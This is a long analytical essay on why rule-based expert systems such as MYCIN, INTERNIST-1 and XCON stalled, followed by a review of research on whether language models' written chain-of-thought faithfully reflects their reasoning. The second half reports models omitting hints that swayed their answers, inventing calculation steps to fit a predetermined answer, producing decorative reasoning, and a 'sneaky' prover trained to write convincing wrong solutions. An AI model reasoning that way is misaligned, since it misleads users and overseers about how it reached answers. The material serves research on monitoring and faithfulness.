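With about 200 users, Intellipath was a success by the standards of medical expert systems. The technology seemed to be doing much better in business, where two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies used it in their daily work in the 1980s, according to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*. But *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes its program as one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to go into operation. Both statements can be true only if most of the companies' systems were small or experimental. Some of the industry's showpieces were small. Software Memories' *AI memories*, an analyst's recollections, describes the standard demonstration by Teknowledge, an expert-system vendor, as a wine adviser with about 40 rules.

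Rule-based programs did spread, then. What stalled was the larger hope that builders could keep adding rules until a program had a specialist's range.

### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

MYCIN's builders stopped developing it in 1978, although their tests showed it chose drugs well. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives some reasons that had little to do with physicians. Two of the team's medical experts were leaving Stanford just as the program needed rules for more kinds of infection. Funding to add rules was hard to find once the program was large and competent. The researchers had also found flaws in MYCIN's design and preferred to work on them in a new system.

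Even so, MYCIN's developers could have tested it in the hospital with little extra effort. They decided against it because they expected physicians to reject it for mundane reasons. Most physicians seemed satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of typed questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the computer was busy, a consultation could take up to an hour.

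*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN team's book, reports that the program usually asked 50 or 60 questions and that clinicians preferred to phone a specialist. The chapter adds that the number of questions rose as the team added rules, so more knowledge would have made the problem worse.

Explanation is not among these reasons, but it is indirectly connected to one of the complaints. Backward chaining made WHY easy to answer, but it also meant that MYCIN controlled the conversation, so a physician who knew the crucial fact had to wait for the program to ask about it. The builders chose backward chaining largely to avoid writing a program that could understand a free description of a patient, so we can't attribute all of this annoyance to explanation.

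Their later chemotherapy program, ONCOCIN, still used rules, but physicians interacted with it very differently. It replaced a paper form they already had to fill in, let them enter data in any order, and took five to seven minutes to use.

### Getting knowledge out of experts

ONCOCIN also had the advantage that written treatment plans already contained most of the knowledge it needed. MYCIN's builders had to get its knowledge from people, a step that *Major Lessons from This Work* calls the "critical bottleneck" in building expert systems.

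Usually a knowledge engineer, a programmer trained for the job, interviewed an expert and turned the answers into rules. The first rules were often too general. Experts found it easier to correct them after seeing the program go wrong on a particular case, so the work went slowly, one case at a time. Tools that let experts enter rules themselves were probably adequate only for very simple subjects, and experts in harder subjects seemed to have less time to give. When experts used different concepts, the team had no method for reaching agreement, and its best solution was to appoint a "czar" to keep the rules consistent.

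The bottleneck extended beyond interviews and rules. It also affected INTERNIST-1, a program intended to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine, which researchers at the University of Pittsburgh began in the early 1970s. Its disease profiles listed an average of 85 findings each. Every finding in a profile had one number for how strongly it suggested the disease and another for how often the disease produced it. The program scored possible diagnoses using these numbers and a separate one for each finding's general importance.

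The project's senior physician, Jack Myers, insisted on using only published findings that two separate groups had reported. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, estimates that each profile took two to four weeks of full-time reading, and that the whole knowledge base has taken about 50 person-years. A colleague later designed a successor that would account for the timing and severity of symptoms. Myers replied that he did not have another "person-century" to give, having already spent a person-decade on the old profiles.

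### Failing outside the encoded subject

Builders could encode only a little knowledge at a time, so they kept to narrow subjects. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) warn that expert systems often don't represent the limits of their knowledge. When John McCarthy told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus, had come from a male patient, the program accepted the information.

McCarthy was trying to fool the program, but an honest user could run into the same weakness. In *What is a deep expert system?*, Keravnou and Washbrook (1989) imagine a program that manages breast cancer. A patient responds well to treatment but then develops lung cancer, which the program doesn't cover. The program cannot recognise that the patient now needs other help, and a rule trace wouldn't reveal the problem, since it can display only the rules that exist.

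INTERNIST-1 had a similar fault. If a disease's profile omitted a finding, the program treated the finding as one the disease never caused and counted it against that diagnosis, even when the diagnosis was correct.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

The best-known commercial expert system was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to check orders for its computers. Customers chose from many components, and some orders left out essential parts or included parts that didn't work together. Attempts to automate the checking with conventional programs had failed.

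John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University delivered XCON in 1980 with about 750 rules. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside Digital, reports that the company's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from the university to take over maintenance, by which time XCON had about 1,000 rules. It soon had 2,500. According to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), it had 6,200 rules by 1987 and about half of them changed every year, which works out to about 60 a week.

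Much of this work was unavoidable, since the company kept changing its products. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, found that some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed almost as fast. But rules made each change harder than it needed to be. As Keravnou and Washbrook explain, rules affect one another through the conditions and conclusions they share, so editing one can change what others do in ways that are hard to foresee. People may therefore be able to read any single rule without understanding how thousands of them behave together. XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987, but Soloway and colleagues say it was becoming harder to change. Digital was rewriting it in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

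The company put up with all this because XCON was valuable. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, was 95–98% accurate, and saved about $25 million a year. Miller reports that INTERNIST-1's knowledge of a typical disease changed by only 1–3% a year. If upkeep alone decided which systems survived, INTERNIST-1 should have survived much more easily than XCON, but no company was saving millions of dollars from its answers.

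To solve the upkeep problem, AT&T's program PROSE stored a description of each product, such as how many circuit packs of each type a shelf could hold, separately from the procedures that used the description. The software detected many contradictions, and product experts could read the descriptions with a little help. In this case, making the knowledge more readable made the system easier to maintain.

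### Cheaper computers and more data

In the 1980s, many developers used Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language of most AI research. The market for them collapsed around 1987, when ordinary workstations and personal computers could run similar software for much less money. The collapse hurt the manufacturers and damaged confidence in AI as a business. But it came nine years after MYCIN's builders had stopped work, so it can't be why physicians stayed away from that system. Cheap computers also helped some expert systems. One member of the INTERNIST-1 team realised that physicians would soon have personal computers in their offices, which led to the system's successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR).

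Methods that learn from data became widespread too late to have caused the stall, since the difficulties with MYCIN and XCON were clear by the mid-1980s. Forbus, in a chapter for the OECD, attributes the faster progress of roughly the past two decades to vast increases in data and computing power. These increases explain why most developers never went back to writing rules by hand. Explicit knowledge remained in use, though. Forbus treats knowledge graphs, which are large networks of stated facts, as a revolution happening alongside deep learning.

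### Skill that experts can't put into words

None of this yet rules out a deeper objection to explainable systems. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell". For instance, people can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus applied a similar idea to expert systems in *Mind over Machine* (1986), arguing that beginners follow rules, while experts respond to a situation based on its resemblance to others they have met. In their view, an expert pressed for rules will fall back on the ones beginners use, so a program built from those rules will never match the expert.

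The people who built these systems had run into this problem themselves. Bobrow and colleagues write that a typical system's behaviour is governed mostly by "knowledge that is articulated by experts", which leaves out anything the experts couldn't articulate. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers says that explaining his diagnoses to a programmer, one small step at a time, was like undergoing psychoanalysis.

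The Dreyfus brothers' account doesn't quite fit what happened next, though. Myers found that he could state much of the anatomy and physiology behind his diagnoses, although he usually used it without conscious thought. The programmer put this knowledge into the first version of the program, which became very slow and got stuck in loops. The team gave up on that version and used the simple scores instead, and the program worked better.

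Rules have also matched experts on narrow tasks, which contradicts the strong claim that they can't. MYCIN's treatment plans for meningitis were about as good as those of Stanford's specialists, and XCON configured nearly all its orders correctly. But in medicine, a person had usually done part of the expert work before the program started. A pathologist using Pathfinder looked through the microscope and told the program which features were present. An INTERNIST-1 user had to describe the patient by choosing from a list of about 5,000 findings. Users still supplied the skill that is hardest to put into words, which seems to me the best support for the tacit-knowledge argument.

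It is less clear that explanation caused this limit. A program that relies on people to write down its knowledge can't contain what they are unable to write down, whether or not it has a WHY command. MYCIN would have been no more able to examine a patient without the command. Explanation could have done harm only by discouraging builders from using another source of knowledge, such as learning from examples. MYCIN's team considered learning from examples but lacked the resources to try it, and they expected difficulty in working out which rule in a long chain had caused a mistake. Learning also didn't always require giving up readability. Ross Quinlan's ID3, a program of the same period, learned decision trees from examples, and a person can read a small tree as easily as a set of rules.

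Good explanations needed knowledge that the task itself did not, such as the reason for the tetracycline rule. Supplying that knowledge meant extra work for the builders of NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN, which helps to explain why better explanations stayed in the laboratory. But it does not explain why expert systems as a whole stalled, because most developers never did this work. They displayed the rules, or text written in advance, and their systems still ran into trouble.

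Keravnou and Washbrook go further and trace poor explanations, inflexible reasoning and difficult maintenance to the same missing knowledge. If they are right, builders who added that knowledge to improve explanations would also have gained some of the improvements in reasoning and maintenance. PROSE gives this some support. However, Keravnou and Washbrook assume that a program should reason as human experts do, and Pathfinder did well using probabilities that no pathologist would calculate.

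### Did programs that explained less do better?

If explanation had been the main obstacle, programs without rule traces should have found users more easily. The medical programs don't show this pattern.

| Program | How it explained itself | Time for one case | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Rule trace | Up to an hour | Never in routine use |
| ONCOCIN | Short justification for each dose | 5 to 7 minutes | Limited use in a clinic from 1981 |
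| INTERNIST-1 | Partial trace, without reasons | 60 to 90 minutes | Remained a research program |
| QMR | Lists of findings for and against a diagnosis | Seconds to a few minutes | Sold in the 1990s, but no longer on sale by 2010 |

INTERNIST-1 had much the same practical problems as MYCIN. It took even longer to use, and only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could run it. QMR fixed both problems but still didn't last. Miller, who helped write it, hypothesizes that sales faltered because buyers had too little training. At medical conferences, even very capable physicians couldn't use QMR productively after an hour's lecture and demonstration. They needed to work through their own problems with an experienced user beside them. Physicians may also not have found the advice worth paying for.

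Some programs that did not use rules like MYCIN's did last. DXplain, which ranks diagnoses using something close to probabilities, appeared in 1986, and *Data Processing and Text Mining Technologies on Electronic Medical Records* describes it as still widely used in American hospitals about three decades later. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* found that Isabel, a program that reminds junior doctors of diagnoses they may have missed, could improve decisions in routine practice, and it singles out access to computers as the barrier.

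Rule-based programs also lasted when they fitted the work. Besides XCON and ONCOCIN, one example was PUFF, which interpreted lung function tests. Its developers built it with EMYCIN, the shell made from MYCIN, but it took measurements directly from the instruments, so nobody had to type them in. There were probably other successes that outsiders never heard about. Software Memories recalls a United Airlines speaker claiming in 1984 that an in-house pricing system earned the company over $100 million a year, after which United kept quiet about it for a long time.

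These are only a handful of programs, with different subjects and users, so we can't rule out that explanation held them back a little. But they make it unlikely that explanation was the main reason for the stall. Time, access and the value of the answer account for much more of it.

### What carries over to language models

A language model learns from text, so building one doesn't require interviewing specialists for years or writing 6,200 rules. It also produces fluent English without MYCIN's templates. We therefore can't use the 50 person-years spent on INTERNIST-1 to estimate how much work it would take to make a language model explain itself, and the history of expert systems provides no figure for the accuracy the model might lose by doing so.

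The history is a better guide to whether people will adopt a system than to what the system can do. People are unlikely to adopt a system that takes an hour to use, even if it explains itself truthfully, but they will put up with a lot of maintenance for one that saves them $25 million a year.

Polanyi's problem also applies to models that learn from examples, but in a different form. Expert systems lacked skills that experts could not put into words. A learned model can acquire skills that no expert has ever described, such as recognising a disease directly from an image, but it may not be able to explain them in words. A developer who insisted on a complete explanation might therefore have to give up some of the skill. How often that would happen depends on the model and the task, and can't be inferred from MYCIN.

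A language model can easily give the reason for the tetracycline rule, because medical textbooks contain it, but that reason may not have affected the model's answer.

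## How faithful is the written reasoning of language models?

MYCIN's trace was faithful because the rules it displayed were translations of the code it ran. A language model's chain of thought is not guaranteed to be faithful. The model uses this text as input when it generates its answer, so the text can influence the answer. But the wording of the question and patterns learned in training can also influence the answer through internal computation that the text may not reflect.

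Researchers still often treat a model's chain of thought as a record of its actual reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 217 of them, the method or a safety claim depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's reasoning. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### How researchers test it

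Nobody can yet compare the text with the whole computation behind it, so researchers usually change something and see what happens to the answer. Suppose someone asks a model how much change Amir gets from £20 after buying four pens at £3 each. The model writes three steps and answers £8:

1. Four pens cost 4 × £3 = £12.
2. Amir pays with £20.
3. £20 − £12 = £8.

In a hint test, a researcher adds a hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is £7". If the model then changes its answer to £7, the hint caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

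A necessity test deletes a step and asks for the answer again. A sufficiency test supplies one step without the others. In this invented example, the results might be:

| Steps the model sees, along with the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | £8 |
| 1 and 3 | £8 |
| 1 and 2 | £12 |
| 1 only | £12 |
| 2 only | £20 |
| 3 only | £8 |

One deletion in three changed the answer, so necessity is 1/3. One step in three was enough by itself, so sufficiency is also 1/3. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, combine the two:

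score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Here the score is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22. It would be 1 if every step were necessary and none were enough alone.

Researchers can also corrupt a step instead of deleting it. If they change £12 to £15 in step 1 and let the model continue, an answer of £5 shows that the model is using the text, while an answer of £8 means that it ignored the mistake or corrected it without saying so. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then adds the correct length of 13 to the other sides without comment, so its correct answer doesn't follow from the written steps.

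### Do models mention the hints they use?

Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early hint test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed explanations that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

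Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions, and the hints changed their answers in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates of 2025 are not typical of all reasoning models. The rates also varied by kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user.

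A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. That seems too strong, since an answer is usually shorter than the reasoning before it and leaves out a lot. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

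These percentages also depend on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In earlier work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

An explanation can include a step made up to fit the answer, which is worse than omitting a hint. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem along with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. When the researchers traced its internal computation, they found that it had worked backward from 4 to 0.8.

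Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A written explanation has to compress a huge computation, so it will leave things out. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the explanations counted as unfaithful. They then had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly increased the chance of mentioning less conspicuous hints, such as black squares marking an option.

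They also took explanations that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that didn't mention the hint, and gave them to the model with the original question and no hint. The hinted answer still became more likely, so the explanations carried some of the hint's influence.

This is good evidence that explanations which fail the hint test can still affect the answer, but I don't think that makes them faithful. The hint changed the answer, so an explanation that omits it leaves out a cause. A reader also normally sees one explanation, not 16. Lack of space doesn't convincingly explain the omissions, because Chen and colleagues found that explanations that omitted hints were longer than those that mentioned them.

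### Do the individual steps matter?

Hint tests concern influences that are missing from the text. Deletion tests ask whether the text that is there does anything.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a large model's reasoning short at different points on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model as much text to process but no content. Its accuracy did not improve, so any benefit from the reasoning came from the words and not just from the extra computing.

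Basu and Chakraborty applied single-step deletion to 16 more recent models. Two of their six tasks were deciding whether a review was positive or negative and solving grade-school maths problems. Some of the results were:

| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
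| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

For the review "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five steps of analysis. Removing any one of them, or all but one, left the answer as "negative". Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative. They conclude that most leading models produce it, and that the exceptions, o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models, are faithful because their developers used reinforcement learning to train them to reason.

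The high scores of those exceptions look suspicious. In the sufficiency test, the model saw the whole review and the one step. Random guessing would get half of these two-way questions right, but o4-mini recovered its answer only 1.6% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-32B 44.3%. A model as good at maths as o4-mini can surely tell whether a review is positive, so it seems more likely that it often failed to answer in a form the software could read. Unreadable answers would also have counted as changed answers in the necessity test.

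Basu and Chakraborty's software at first misread many of Claude Opus's answers on a task of sorting news by topic. When they fixed the software, the model's measured necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%.

Unreadable answers would raise the necessity scores, so they can't easily explain the low ones. The finding that many models' steps can be removed one at a time without effect is therefore more reliable than the finding that reinforcement learning makes steps matter. However, the test used only the written response, so it may miss reasoning that a model does in separate, hidden text.

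A model's written reasoning can be useful even when individual steps can be removed without changing the answer. Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of maths problems right when it had to answer immediately and 96% when it could reason first, yet removing a single step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding, meaning that the model needs to write something but no particular sentence is essential.

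### When deletion mistakes redundancy for unfaithfulness

Kimi's result has a simpler possible explanation, which also applies to the pens example. Deleting step 1 may have changed nothing because step 3 repeats the £12, and deleting step 2 may have changed nothing because the question already mentions £20. The model may have used both steps when they were present and taken the same number from elsewhere when either was deleted.

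If a model solves a problem in two ways and writes out both, deleting any one step leaves the other solution intact. Each step then has zero necessity, even if every step contributed.

Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this out with a calculation. If a model has *k* independent routes to its answer, they argue, deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them, so necessity can't be more than 1/*k*. GPT-5.4's necessity on reviews was 0.1%, or 1/1,000. They conclude that the model would need at least 1,000 routes to judge a short review, which is absurd.

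But the inequality sets a maximum number of routes, not a minimum. If necessity is at most 1/*k*, then *k* is at most 1/necessity, so GPT-5.4 has no more than 1,000 routes, and two would be enough to explain the result.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, checked a deletion measure against human judgement. The measure was the average change in the probability of a model's answer when one step of its explanation was removed. They tested it on *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of about 1,300 explanations from four models that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. If the measure worked, faithful explanations would usually score higher than unfaithful ones. Among the 633 explanations with enough data, a faithful explanation scored higher than an unfaithful one only about 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

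The suggested reason is that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while one that has built an explanation around a predetermined answer may be unable to repair it. Deleting a step would then do more damage to the made-up explanation and make it look more faithful.

The human labels aren't ground truth either, because the people who assigned them couldn't see the models' computation and probably knew which answers were correct. Angdembay and colleagues therefore tested the measure on a second set of problems, in which a hint had changed the model's answer from wrong to right and the model hadn't mentioned the hint. The measure again gave the opposite of the expected result. But as they acknowledge, the comparison group consisted of problems the model had solved without help, so one would expect the model to be less affected by missing reasoning steps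 in that group.

Necessity is thus poor evidence of whether an explanation is true. Lanham and colleagues also deleted the whole text, which tests a narrower question more reliably. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need to write anything to reach it.

### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Even if some steps affect the answer, a reader has to be able to find them. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* without deleting any steps. They stopped a small model after each step of a maths solution, had it finish the solution 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed that rate by more than ten percentage points and the change lasted.

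In one geometry solution, the model wrote two sentences that look equally important on the page, each about a mistake it might have made. The first, about whether it had misunderstood the problem, didn't change its chance of reaching the final answer. The later one, about whether it had put point A in the wrong place, led it to find a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

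Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, and Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify them from the text. On a measure of how well it found these rare steps, the best judge scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Specially trained judges reached about half of that maximum on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10–20% on correct solutions.

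The judges were models. People might do better, but they would have only the same text. The 2% also isn't the share of steps the model used. Du and colleagues explain that a step can be logically essential and still score zero if the model was always going to get it right.

Davis's medical expert used MYCIN's trace to find the cause of a wrong diagnosis, and the results for wrong answers offer some hope of doing the same with a language model. When the trained judges flagged only the top 0.5% of steps in wrong solutions, at least 55% of the flagged steps were consequential. But some of this success may be trivial, because the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer.

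### Are more capable models more faithful?

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues compared a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to one with 175 billion. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the smaller model's answer more often, which they treated as a sign that its reasoning was more faithful. They suggested that people who need faithful explanations might have to choose a less capable model.

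Bentham and Stringham (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, reproduced this pattern in other families of models under certain conditions. But some weak models favour particular answer options, which affects how often their answers change. Once Bentham and Stringham corrected for this, the measure closely followed accuracy (R² = 0.74). A model that can answer a question without writing out its reasoning will keep the same answer after writing it, so the test may have measured ability more than honesty. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found that larger models relied less on the last part of their reasoning, but its results do not show whether this came from greater ability or from memorised answers.

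Size seems to matter less in newer comparisons. Young tested models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and found that a model's family and training were better predictors than its size of how often it acknowledged hints. In Basu and Chakraborty's study, MiniMax-M2.5 had a necessity score of 37% on reviews and Qwen3.5-122B had a score of 0%, although both use about 10 billion parameters for each word they produce.

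People labelled 45% of the explanations for wrong answers in *FaithCoT-Bench* as unfaithful, compared with 14% of those for right answers. But *FaithCoT-Bench* also found that stronger models still produced many unfaithful explanations, and that higher accuracy didn't reliably bring more faithfulness.

Xiong and colleagues followed the same models as they improved, which avoids comparing models that differ in many ways at once. Early gains in monitorability depended on the training data. In the first 300 steps, the monitorability score rose by as much as 0.17 when the models practised following precise instructions, but by only 0.06 when they practised science questions. Science training made one model harder to monitor on code. When the smaller model trained only on instructions, it became easier to monitor but substantially worse at its other tasks, so capability and monitorability can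 move in opposite directions.

Some of the gains may also be less useful than they look. In the models that scored best, the answer tended to depend more on the question and less on the written reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could make models seem easier to monitor than they are, because a model could mention whatever was in the question without using its written reasoning to reach the answer.

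### Does hard work have to appear in the text?

The most important reply to this evidence is that many of the tests are too easy. A model can tell that "very, very slow" is a complaint without writing five sentences of reasoning. Du and colleagues cite work by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. We would expect this if a long calculation has to pass through the text, as Korbak and colleagues argue.

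Several of the results above fit this view. Lanham and colleagues found that models relied more on their reasoning as addition problems got longer. In Du and colleagues' study, solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, almost always had at least one consequential step, while solutions to easier problems included such steps less often. Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. In three models whose reasoning had looked decorative, necessity was between 28% and 35% on these reviews, compared with between 3% and 18% on reviews with a single clear signal.

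Xiong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. The models they tested were less monitorable on larger logic puzzles and harder science questions. They suspect that a model relies on the planted hint without explaining how when a problem is beyond its ability.

I think the two findings are compatible. A hint that gives away the answer makes a hard problem easy, so the model no longer needs to do the work it would otherwise have written out. Du and colleagues saw something like this when they asked a small model for moral judgements: 58% of its responses contained a consequential step without a hint, but only 15% did when a hint was given.

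Difficult tasks therefore offer some protection against hidden reasoning, but only for the work that the task requires. A model that needs 50 steps to plan something will probably have to write many of them down. But it can be swayed by a user's opinion, recognise a question from its training data, or favour option B in a multiple-choice question without writing any of this down.

### What this means for the tax

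The evidence supports the by-product view, that good reasoning produces an explanation with almost no extra work, only where the text helps to produce the answer. GPT-5.4's five sentences about a slow film took very little work to generate, and removing them one at a time has almost no effect on the answer. But this doesn't show that a faithful explanation would take as little work, because nobody has established that these sentences are faithful. A faithful account of that answer might be a single sentence, or it might involve patterns that the model can't put into words.

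The same problem affects the formula for the capability tax. The constrained score has to come from a system that explains itself faithfully. If researchers use any system that writes readable steps, they may measure a tax near zero even though the steps have nothing to do with how the system found the answer, as could have happened with Kim and Lee's translator.

The by-product view is much stronger on hard problems, but the model's free-text reasoning may still omit a hint or shortcut that determined the answer. Reporting these too is an additional requirement, and a high score on the problems does not show how much meeting it would limit what the model can do.

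## What does it cost to train a model to reason legibly and faithfully?

Developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct answers. This does not specifically reward clear writing or disclosure of hints the model used. Developers can add a second reward for either, but the model may become less accurate as a result.

### Keeping to one language

The best-known case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models built from the same base model, which had only learned to predict text. One, R1-Zero, went straight into reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers and for marking its reasoning as separate from its answer. Its score on the 2024 AIME maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through.

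The base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text, and R1-Zero's rewards didn't depend on which language it used. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in another family of models. On 500 competition maths problems in Chinese, that family's base model switched languages in 14.8% of cases, and a version trained to give answers people like did so in 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers, switched in 77.4%. In a training run they followed step by step, the mixed-language attempts were more often correct, so the algorithm reinforced them.

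Their results don't entirely fit DeepSeek's account, because R1-Zero mixed languages less often than R1, its more readable successor. They suggest this may be because they had the models always choose the most likely next word.

For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

To keep its model's reasoning in one language, DeepSeek added the fraction of words in the target language directly to the reward for the answer. A 1,000-word English chain of thought with 50 Chinese words would add 0.95. If a correct answer is worth 1, a correct answer with half its reasoning in English earns 1.5 and a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English earns 1, so perfect English can't make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

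The language reward can still have a strong effect. The algorithm compared 16 attempts at each question and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. When all 16 were correct, they differed mainly in language, so the language reward determined which ones the algorithm reinforced.

DeepSeek measured the effect of the language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward made little difference to the model's maths score and slightly lowered its coding score. Guo and colleagues accepted what they call a slight degradation because people prefer readable reasoning. The comparison is fair because only the reward changed, but R1, which has 671 billion parameters, may not lose the same amount.

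Comparing R1-Zero with R1 itself is tempting but misleading. DeepSeek published scores for the stages in between, and the last column below applies the formula for the capability tax to them, with 15.6% as the baseline:

| Model | What DeepSeek had just done | AIME 2024 | Share of R1-Zero's gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Rewarded correct answers and format | 77.9% | – |
| R1 Dev1 | Trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 30% |
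| R1 Dev2 | Added reinforcement learning, with the language reward | 74.0% | 6% |
| R1 Dev3 | Trained on more examples, including general writing | 78.1% | About 0% |
| R1 | Added a second stage of reinforcement learning | 79.8% | −3% |

The performance lost to readable reasoning could be 30% or slightly negative, depending on the training stage. The big drop came before the language reward was added, and DeepSeek attributes it to having too few examples. The final model did worse than R1-Zero on some tests, such as a Chinese maths olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%), and much better on others, such as coding. Too much changed between the stages for these figures to isolate the effect of readable language on performance.

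Li and colleagues banned language mixing in a finished model. When they blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words in response to Chinese questions, its accuracy on the 500 maths problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. One possible reason is that some terms are clearer or shorter in one language. The English word "undefined" is one unit of text for the model, while its Chinese equivalents take two units and are more ambiguous. But the model did better on problems from China's college entrance exam when it had to stay in Chinese.

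*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes similar results from other studies. Making models reason in the user's language tends to lower accuracy, especially in languages with little training text, but helps on questions about local culture. These bans probably lower accuracy more than training would, since the models had no chance to adapt to them.

The benefit of mixing languages also looks small in some tests. *x1* (2026) compared a model's answers before and after further training. On a multilingual version of AIME, the net improvement was 0.85% where language mixing had increased and 0.11% where it had decreased. On an easier test, the figures were 0.26% and 0.21%. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more as tasks get harder, so a ban on mixing could hurt performance more on hard problems.

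A developer may not need to accept even a small loss in performance, though. A bilingual person can read reasoning that switches between English and Chinese, and another model can translate it for everyone else.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Text in one language can still be impossible to follow. Kirchner and colleagues tried to make solutions checkable with a prover–verifier game. The prover is a large model that solves grade-school maths problems, and the verifier is a much smaller one that judges the solutions. In the main experiments, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing in its initial training. Each round went as follows:

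1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The prover practised two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. As a "sneaky" prover, it earned them for convincing solutions that were wrong.
3. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training material, returned both models to their starting state and began again.

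The sneaky role was meant to stop the verifier from relying on style. In an example from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. By the third round, the sneaky prover was multiplying Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and then continuing correctly to reach 75, so a verifier has to check the steps to catch the error.

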